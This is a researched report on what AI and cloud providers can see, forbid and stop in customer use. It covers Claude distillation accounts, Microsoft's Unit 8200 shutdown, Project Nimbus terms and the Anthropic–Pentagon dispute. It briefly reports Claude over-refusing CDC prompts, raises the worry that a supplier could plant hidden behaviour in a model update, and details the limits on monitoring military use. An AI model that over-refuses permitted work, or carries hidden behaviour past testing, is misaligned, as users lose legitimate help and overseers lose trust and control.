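The most detailed public figures on false accounts come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids customers from distilling Claude to build a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

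| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Nearly 80% |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | About 20% |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 1% |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two. Anthropic also found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and carried other customers' traffic.

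The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and used the figures to argue for stricter export controls. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. But Just Security notes that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same activity on their own systems. This is reasonable evidence that large-scale evasion happened, but weaker evidence for the exact counts, which nobody outside Anthropic can easily check.

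The counts cover only accounts that Anthropic found, so they do not show how many it missed. They also predate the ID checks of April 2026, so they cannot be used to judge whether those checks work. Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts mainly from technical records, such as IP addresses and details of the requests, which helped it identify customers whose account data were false.

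A limit of one account per verified person would make such a campaign harder. The buyer would need 24,000 people willing to show their documents, or would have to send more traffic through fewer accounts. With 100 accounts, each would have to handle about 160,000 exchanges, a volume the provider could hardly overlook. Verified organisations are harder to limit this way because a large company can have a good reason to send millions of requests.

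### Biometric data and lawful users

Opponents of the checks worry most about the biometric data, because a user can't replace a stolen face scan with a new face, as they could a password. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes anger on Reddit about the new terms and about Persona. An investment firm co-founded by Peter Thiel has invested in both Persona and Anthropic, although Persona's chief operating officer replied that Thiel has no role in running the company. A more serious concern is how Persona uses the data. Gizmodo reports that researchers found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, after which the chat service Discord dropped its plan to use Persona for age checks.

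Anthropic says that its contracts limit how Persona may use the data and that Persona encrypts it. Anthropic also promises not to share the data for marketing. These limits are useful, but a court could still order the images disclosed, or a hacker could steal them. The GDPR puts biometric data used to identify someone in a special category, which companies may process only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. Anthropic's policy says users may "choose" to verify their identity. If users who refuse lose their accounts, they have little free choice, though Techzine found the consequences of refusing unclear.

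Checks can also shut out people who are allowed to use the service. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had submitted Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) described one of them, a paying subscriber and Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Claude is available in New Zealand, but the subscriber reported losing access immediately after submitting a Russian passport. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences.

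These reports do not prove that users were banned because of their nationality. Anthropic's published rules do not bar Russian citizens as such. People who passed the check had little reason to post about it, so the complaints are not a measure of how often Russian users lose access. Something suspicious about an account may have led to both the check and the ban. An earlier version of the help page listed other grounds for banning someone after verification, including opening an account from an unsupported location. A Russian citizen living abroad might have done that before moving.

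Reports from Chinese passport holders suggest the same thing. Some lost access after verification and others kept it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. A ban on Chinese passports could produce that result only if it were enforced unevenly. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by telling each banned user which rule applied. Banned users can appeal, but those who received only a general message about "signals" have little to argue against.

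Some of the people excluded by access checks will use downloadable models instead, and the makers of those models will never see their prompts. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in the Amazon report shows that downloadable models are a real alternative for routine security work. They are a weaker substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Checks on access to the strongest models can therefore still deny attackers some capabilities, until a downloadable model can do the same work.

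## Two cloud contracts with the Israeli state compared

A provider learns little from checking a customer's identity when the customer is a government. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all knew they were selling cloud computing to the Israeli state, but their contracts gave them very different degrees of control over how it used their services.

A provider may be able to see how a customer uses its technology, forbid a use by contract, or stop it by cutting off the service. Each of these powers can exist without the others. For example, a provider can forbid mass surveillance without being able to tell whether a customer is doing it, and it can close an account without opening the customer's files. Microsoft sells to Israel's defence ministry on its standard terms. Google and Amazon sell to the whole government, including the military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Israeli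 officials drafted and the companies signed in 2021.

### From "no evidence" to a shutdown

In May 2025, Microsoft reported that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that its terms had been breached. The finding did not cover systems Microsoft could not see, such as customers' own servers. But the allegations that followed concerned Azure, which runs in Microsoft's own data centres.

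The Guardian published the allegations on 6 August with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. According to +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the military's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Intelligence sources told the journalists that officers had used the larger collection to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arrests in the West Bank. Several also insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

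The journalists interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units buy Microsoft's cloud services, and the documents did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

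Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The army denied ever working with Microsoft on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft later found.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run a second review, with technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions for one unit of the ministry. The company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry kept many other agreements, including its Office and Windows licences.

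### What business records can prove

Microsoft and its lawyers examined the company's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and staff messages, but did not open the ministry's files. Such records contain usage metadata, and the correspondence may also show what the customer told Microsoft's staff about the project.

The amount of data stored is weak evidence of what the data contains. The Guardian equated the 11,500 terabytes with roughly 200 million hours of audio, which works out at 57.5 megabytes an hour, or about 128 kilobits per second. A standard digital phone line carries 64 kilobits per second, so at that rate the same space would hold 400 million hours of calls. It could instead hold other kinds of files, such as drone footage.

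Correspondence with a customer can help a provider work out what its services are being used for. The leaked documents indicate that Unit 8200 told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. One intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary also heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. "It's pretty clear what it is," the source told the journalists. Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with the unit while building it a separate area within Azure. An engineer who helps design a system to store a million calls an hour learns something about its purpose, even without listening to the calls.

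Microsoft could not tell from these records whose voices were on the recordings, whether the unit recorded everyone or only suspects, or whether a particular call led to an airstrike. So Smith wrote of evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting and did not announce a proven breach. Microsoft didn't need the proof a criminal court would require, because it was deciding only whether to keep selling a service. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. This is a sensible way to settle doubts without reading the files, because the customer knows what they contain. Microsoft has not reported how the ministry answered.

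Some evidence about the content emerged a year later from an American criminal case. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, had given the FBI six recordings of his phone calls from that day. In a document for the FBI, a Shin Bet representative wrote that Israeli authorities could no longer reach the originals because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that stored them. If so, at least some intercepted calls were on Microsoft's cloud, though one suspect's calls don't show that the military recorded the whole population.

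#### Why the first review found nothing

The May review also used interviews and documents, so the method alone does not explain why it missed what the second review found. One difference is that, before the second review, the journalists had named a unit, a country and a type of data, so the investigators knew where to look. Smith thanked The Guardian and noted that some of the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. An intelligence officer who works with the recordings knows what they are, but Microsoft would have had to open the files or persuade someone like that officer to talk to find out.

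Privacy explains only part of the failure, because some of the clues were in Microsoft's own documents. Arab News, citing The Guardian, reported concerns that staff in Israel had concealed important details from senior management. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Human Rights and Business, goes further, concluding that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. That is plausible, but Microsoft has published no finding that any employee misled it.

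### The reforms of June 2026

Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. The summary announces five follow-up steps:

1. Microsoft will strengthen its reviews of national-security work before it signs contracts.
2. It will review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
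3. It will periodically reconsider its rules on acceptable use and how they apply, for example when a project grows or a war begins.
4. It will give employees more guidance on those rules and on when to refer a question to someone more senior.
5. It will give employees more ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous channel that already exists.

The steps should help Microsoft use what its employees already know, and may help it refuse a risky project at the start. In the weeks after 7 October 2023, Microsoft reviewed Israel's requests for emergency help in rescuing hostages case by case, approving some and refusing others. A pre-contract review could apply similar scrutiny to ordinary sales. The third step still matters because a customer can change how it uses the technology after signing.

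None of the steps lets Microsoft see more of what customers do. Little had changed in this respect by December 2026, when two campaign groups filed a new complaint asking the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft for hosting parts of the app Al Munasseq. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* explains that Palestinians must use the app to apply for Israeli permits to work, get medical treatment or visit family. Microsoft answered that it does not monitor customers' workloads, "for data protection reasons", but that all customers must follow its terms.

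Outsiders cannot judge how well the steps fit the problem, because Microsoft has published only a summary of its findings. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), a statement from a coalition of legal groups, asks Microsoft to release the complete report and investigate all its contracts with the Israeli government.

#### The departures at Microsoft Israel

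The summary also leaves out management departures at Microsoft Israel. In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of the subsidiary, announced that he was leaving after four years. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, linked his departure to an inquiry into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers responsible for governance also left, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026).

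Ynet News' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel* reported that a team from abroad had spent time in Israel examining how reliably the branch reported to global management. Microsoft's leaders apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were also breaking its terms and that local staff were ignoring it. Globes reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli branch, but company sources denied this to Ynet.

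Microsoft confirmed only that Haimovich was stepping down. The timing and the reported departures of governance staff make a connection with the inquiry likely, but they do not show what Haimovich or the others knew about the recordings.

### Employees who may not tell their employer

The review of security clearances addresses a gap in knowledge inside the provider. A clearance is a government's permission for a person to receive secret information. Davies and Abraham (2026) specify in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that these clearances come from foreign governments.

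Suppose an Israeli employee of an American provider has such a clearance. The defence ministry tells her what a storage project is for so she can design it properly, and Israeli law forbids her to tell anyone who lacks a clearance. Her managers in the United States later ask whether the project breaks the company's rules. She may commit a crime if she answers fully, but if she says nothing, they may conclude there is nothing to report. The people who enforce the contract then don't know the end use, even though someone at the provider does.

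An employee may also stay silent out of loyalty to the customer. Some engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it, and The Guardian reported that Microsoft's inquiry considered whether Israeli staff felt divided loyalties. Training can teach cleared employees who are bound by legal secrecy when to ask for help, but it won't do much about someone who has decided to protect the customer.

A provider could appoint a reviewer with a security clearance who tells headquarters only whether a project complies with its rules. Headquarters would then depend on someone whose clearance the customer can withdraw. The provider could also refuse any project whose purpose it is not allowed to know, but it would lose much of its military business. Microsoft has promised clearer guidance for employees and clearer communication with governments, but it has not said whether it will adopt either approach.

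Google planned for this kind of secrecy before it won the Nimbus contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* describes two confidential Google reports, one from just before the company won the contract and one from afterwards. Both provide for a "Classified Team" of Israeli citizens at Google with security clearances, who receive information that they are not allowed to share with the rest of the company. The team also trains with Israeli security agencies and takes part in joint drills. Google noted that it did not share information in this way with any other country. The arrangement may help Google protect the cloud against attack, but it prevents the employees closest to the customer from telling Google's compliance staff everything they learn.

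### What Google and Amazon agreed to

Google expected the Israeli data centre to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from banks and other companies as well as the state. The first report, from January 2021, warned that Israel could use Google's services in human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how the government used its software and could not restrict which information or services the government, including the defence ministry and the Shin Bet, moved to the cloud.

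Google had hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to examine the human rights risks. It advised Google to withhold machine learning and other AI tools from the Israeli military. A provider can follow such advice without monitoring anyone, because the advice limits what the customer can buy. But Google would have had to negotiate that limit before signing. The Intercept reported in 2022 that the defence ministry had access to Google Cloud's full range of AI tools. Google's report also recommended seeking further assurances from Israel. It is unclear whether Google obtained any.

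The Nimbus contract replaced Google's and Amazon's usual terms. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a 63-page overview on the Israeli government's public procurement site, according to which only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The Finance Ministry keeps those terms confidential. A separate document, on the software that other firms sell through Nimbus, rules out any restriction on use, including "permitted use" rules.

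According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, show that Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend services even if Israel breaks their ordinary terms. If they did, they would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The state may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Google's second report adds that Israel can extend the contract for up to 23 years and that Google would have little ability to leave.

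#### The signal about foreign courts

Foreign courts can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data and forbid it to tell the customer. The leaked contract reportedly includes a way around such a gag order. Within 24 hours of handing over Israeli data, the company must pay the Israeli government a sum based on the international dialling code of the country that received it. The payment is 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1) and 3,900 shekels for Italy (code 39). If identifying the country this way would break the gag order, the company pays 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), which reveals only that some country has obtained data.

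Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands might "collide" with American law. Several former US prosecutors and other lawyers told The Guardian that the payments could violate a company's duty to keep an order secret, though some thought the payments might comply with the letter of the law. The companies did not answer when asked whether they had made such a payment.

#### The companies' answers

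Google denied that it was involved in anything illegal or that it would evade its legal duties in any country. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality obligations when it receives a binding order. The Finance Ministry said the claim that Israel makes companies break the law was baseless. In these responses, none of the three denied that the clause exists.

Google has also maintained that ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This may be partly true. According to Google's second report, the government agreed to the acceptable use policy, and a separate contract, code-named "Natrolite", covers classified work. But Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defence ministry and the Shin Bet. According to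 the same report, conflicts between Google's terms and the government's requirements are resolved in the way that most favours the customer. A provider can do little to enforce a ban on harmful use if the customer wins every disagreement about what the ban means and the provider may not cut off the service.

The evidence is stronger for Google than for Amazon because the internal reports are Google's. Amazon said only that it respects its customers' privacy and has no visibility into their workloads.

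| Power | Microsoft's standard terms | Project Nimbus, according to the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a use | Bills, usage metadata and staff correspondence, but no content | "Very limited visibility" for Google; none into workloads, by Amazon's account |
| Forbidding a use | Microsoft bans mass surveillance of civilians | Israel may use any service within Israeli law; Google says its acceptable use policy also applies |
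| Stopping a use | Microsoft disabled some subscriptions in September 2025 | The companies may not suspend service, even for a breach of their ordinary terms |

The two contracts differ least in what the companies can see. If journalists published equally detailed allegations about recordings on Amazon's cloud, Amazon could search its own emails and bills as Microsoft did, but it might have no right to act on what it found.

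### Israel's case for the Nimbus terms

The Israeli documents and public statements suggest an argument with three premises:

1. A state, not a foreign company, should decide how to defend its people within its own laws.
2. A state cannot safely depend on services that a supplier may withdraw whenever it comes under pressure.
3. Foreign courts should not be able to obtain a state's security data or cut off its services.

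If these are true, Israel had good reason to insist on terms that prevent Google and Amazon from interfering.

The first premise appeals to democratic accountability, since voters can remove a government but not Microsoft's president. However, Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so this accountability does not protect the people on the recordings. A government limited only by its own law can also change that law. Berger (2025) argues in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that courts in many democracies tend to defer to the government on national security, and that Unit 8200 had strong incentives to expand surveillance after failing to prevent the October 2023 attack. These are reasons to want an outside check, but they do not show that a company with commercial interests and little access to the facts would be a good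 one.

The case of al-Muhtadi's recordings supports the second premise. In September 2025 Israeli military officials told reporters that the unit had backed up its data before the shutdown and that its operations were undamaged. The later Shin Bet document suggests that the backups missed at least some recordings. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt the process of authenticating the six copies, and no ruling had been reported by mid-October 2026. Cutting off a security service can therefore affect people outside the dispute, including victims waiting for a trial. But a state could protect itself against this with a notice period and a right to retrieve its data, without a permanent ban on suspension.

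In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws requiring companies to look for human rights violations in their supply chains could lead to court orders restricting services to Israel. European privacy complaints followed, including one by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties about the stored calls, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel under Nimbus. Storing data there offers some protection, but American authorities can still compel American companies to hand over data stored abroad.

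A state can reasonably ask its supplier to challenge such orders in court. The secret payment is harder to justify, because courts impose gag orders partly to keep suspects from learning of an investigation and destroying evidence. If the investigation concerned abuses by Israeli officials, the payment would alert the government they work for. The third premise supports contesting foreign orders openly, but not helping a customer evade them.

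### The critics' case against both contracts

Human rights groups criticise Microsoft as well as the Nimbus companies. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) reports that the organisation joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in a letter, made public in October 2025, asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by Israeli authorities. The groups argue more broadly that companies must avoid contributing to serious abuses, that there is credible evidence that Israel uses cloud services in such abuses, and that a provider cannot meet its responsibility if it can neither see nor stop a use of its services.

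The first claim draws on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should look for harm connected with their business and act on what they find. The principles are voluntary, but Google and Microsoft both say they follow them, so neither can easily dismiss them. A better objection is that companies are badly placed to judge a war. Berger asks why a company that withdraws Azure should not also withdraw Word, Excel or Windows. The answer may depend on how closely a product is tied to the abuse. Microsoft's engineers built a special storage area for Unit 8200, whereas the army would use Excel much as any other organisation would. Microsoft made roughly this distinction when it disabled particular subscriptions and left the Office licences in place.

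The evidence for the second claim is uneven. Microsoft's records support the reports of large-scale storage and AI use. The link to airstrikes comes from unnamed intelligence sources, and the army says it follows international law. An Israeli commander credited the Nimbus companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, which confirms military use but not that the services were used in any specific unlawful attack.

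The same service can also inform a decision not to attack. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression in Israel’s war on Gaza* recounts how an intelligence source used Amazon's cloud to learn who was inside a building full of refugees and sick people. The army called off the strike because it didn't know where in the building its target was and feared for Israel's image. A critic can reply that the system made the strike easier to plan. A provider that sees only the volume of data could not tell whether the army had attacked or decided not to.

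The third claim would rule out too much if it required every provider to see every use. Hospitals and banks also buy services that the provider cannot inspect. But those providers can normally close an account when credible evidence arrives from elsewhere, as Microsoft did. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that Google's acceptance that it could not screen Israel's use regularly contradicts the whole idea of due diligence. (Whether it also creates legal liability is a separate matter.)

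The critics have a stronger case against the Nimbus terms than against all sales to Israel's government. A provider that can't see how a military uses its services should at least keep the right to stop providing them, or else withhold the products most likely to cause serious harm. Cybersecurity for hospitals or payroll software for a ministry raises much less concern, and the evidence about Unit 8200 is little reason to withdraw either.

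### When the customer can go elsewhere

Microsoft's shutdown ended its role in storing the calls, but the recordings may already have moved to another provider. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 quickly moved its collection out of the Netherlands after the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's summary mentions press reports of a move to a competitor. None of the three companies has publicly confirmed that the recordings reached Amazon.

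Fifty days passed between The Guardian's article and the shutdown. A careful review gives a customer time to copy its files, but an immediate shutdown based on a newspaper report could punish an innocent customer. A provider could reduce this conflict by freezing exports while it investigates, but a military would then have even more reason to avoid a provider that might withhold its data.

If the recordings did go to Amazon, they went to a company that is reportedly not allowed to cut off Israel's service. When one provider enforces its rules, the most disputed work can therefore move to providers with less power to enforce theirs. The competition for Nimbus may already have had this effect. Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* cites a Guardian report that Microsoft lost the bid partly because it would not accept some of Israel's terms.

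A provider that acts alone can still have some effect. Microsoft no longer supplies the services it disabled, and moving thousands of terabytes takes time and money. The shutdown also showed other governments that a provider may enforce its terms against a military. Israeli newspapers described it as the first time a major American technology company had openly imposed sanctions on Israel. But governments that expect such treatment may respond by demanding contracts like Nimbus.

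Even common rules for all cloud providers might not end the practice. One source familiar with the Azure project told +972 that moving the data to Microsoft cost considerably more than buying servers and processors would have. Other sources said that military servers could not hold so much data. If the first source is right, an army that was determined enough could store the calls itself, and no provider would then have any of the three powers.

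Israel's defence ministry has already moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to Globes. It reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for desktop software and other simple applications.

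## Classified networks: what an AI company can see of military use

Google and Microsoft employ people with foreign security clearances who may not tell headquarters everything they learn. The US military keeps AI companies at a greater distance, because it runs their models on closed networks that few of their employees can enter. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic put unusually detailed evidence about this arrangement into court records. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and the court documents use that name.)

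### Clearance, need to know and closed networks

Under American rules, a person may see classified information only if they have a security clearance, have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and need the information for official work. Because of the last condition, called "need to know", a Top Secret clearance does not entitle anyone to read every Top Secret file, and an office can refuse access even to a general who does not need the information.

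Companies also need clearances. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clearance allowed Anthropic to support secret projects, but it did not give anyone at the company a general right to learn what the military did with Claude.

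The military keeps classified information on networks separated from the public internet. New software can come in after security testing, but information should leave only after an authorised person has reviewed it. The records a provider normally collects, such as token counts, logins and flagged prompts, therefore stay inside unless the government releases them.

A company can have staff on a classified network and still not know how the customer uses its model. Suppose an AI company sends a cleared engineer to a military headquarters to repair a slow model. She notices that analysts are using it to sort intercepted messages, many of them apparently sent by Americans, and the contract forbids using the model on Americans' messages. She is not allowed to tell her manager, who has no clearance, or the company's chief lawyer, who has clearance but no need to know about this operation. She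 can raise the matter with the military's own lawyers or inspectors, but they do not work for the company.

The company could enforce its contract only if someone with authority over the contract had a clearance, a recognised need to know, and a way to act without revealing classified information. Even then, the company could not tell its other employees or the public why it had acted.

### How Claude reached the military

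Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform approved for secret information in late 2024. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* says that, by public accounts, it was the first large language model inside classified systems. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude was also available through Amazon's Top Secret cloud. From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. That July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

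Palantir was an integrator, so it stood between Anthropic and the people using Claude. Albergotti writes that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a Palantir application, where they often make the software easier to use or help search data. Anthropic depended on Palantir for much of its information about how Claude was used, but Palantir declines on principle to control how the US government uses its technology.

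Anthropic's policy for the military was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, American special forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in the preparations. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Albergotti writes that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, and argues that it played no meaningful part in the capture.

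The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior administration official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*). The official thought the question implied disapproval, because people had been shot. According to Albergotti, the executives spoke at a regular check-in between the two companies, and the Palantir executive reported the exchange to the Pentagon. Anthropic called this account false and denied having discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with any partner beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

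The later court case did not settle the disagreement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, declared that in a conversation with a software vendor, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. This is probably the same exchange, although the court's order does not name the raid. The California court found no record of whether the executive's doubts concerned Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed that the company had no objection.

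Anthropic says it never asked an integrator whether the military had used its model. If it did ask, as the official says, that suggests it had no records of such use. The Pentagon's reaction gives employees of any AI supplier good reason not to ask.

Anthropic also told Axios that it could not comment on whether any particular operation, classified or not, had used Claude. A company would give that answer whether it knew and had to keep the secret or did not know.

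### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The contract talks had begun before the raid. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

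A supplier can also learn about planned uses through its restrictions, because an honest customer who wants an exception has to ask for one. Albergotti recalls that contractors for federal law enforcement asked Anthropic for exceptions, including for the surveillance of US citizens, and that Anthropic refused. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. But Anthropic would have learned about a planned use from such a call, which nobody would need to make under "all lawful uses" terms.

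On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He warned that if it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

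Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, under two different laws.

| Court | Main law at issue | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court, Northern California | The Constitution and a 2010 law on sabotage of military systems | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic: the measures were unlawful retaliation, and it did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk |
| Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one: it could exclude Claude from its systems |

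The D.C. Circuit judges held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 the court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

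Meanwhile the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI, and said it wanted to avoid "AI vendor lock", according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

### What Anthropic can see and change after delivery

The Pentagon first justified the designation by arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. To answer that argument, Anthropic had to explain how little control it has. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, described the arrangement in a sworn declaration that the California court drew on heavily.

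| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on a military system |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Anthropic can examine some, depending on the route and the contract | Anthropic cannot view them |
| Automated monitoring | Can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot intervene |
| Changing the model | Anthropic can replace the models it runs itself | Anthropic can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test first |
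| Switching it off | Anthropic can suspend accounts on its own service | Anthropic cannot |
| Usage policy | Anthropic can back it with technical checks | A contractual promise that Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

Someone on the military's side could presumably read the risk scores, so the evidence of a forbidden use might exist without ever reaching Anthropic.

The account of Anthropic's limited access is about as reliable as anything public on the subject. It comes from a declaration by an Anthropic executive, and the company had a strong interest in showing that it could not interfere. But the government had strong reason to contradict the declaration and offered no evidence against it. Michael declared on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk of a harmful update. The government also conceded that Anthropic's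 technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The fear of a harmful update is harder to dismiss, because a supplier could train hidden behaviour into a new model and testing might miss it. But that fear would apply equally to OpenAI, Google or any other supplier. At the appeal hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's lack of trust in the vendor were reason enough to exclude that vendor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

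Anthropic lacks "direct visibility" into military use, according to the court, but it may still learn about that use indirectly. It responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and it had check-ins with Palantir. Complaints about refusals can be especially informative. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it, which required learning something about the agency's work. If a model answers everything, its users have no such reason to contact the supplier.

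A company can also influence use it cannot see by training its model to refuse certain requests, because the model keeps its trained behavior wherever it runs. Anthropic had already reduced this influence for military customers. Özden (2026) points out in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that Anthropic, in its own complaint in the lawsuit, describes Claude Gov as less prone to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations and threat analysis.

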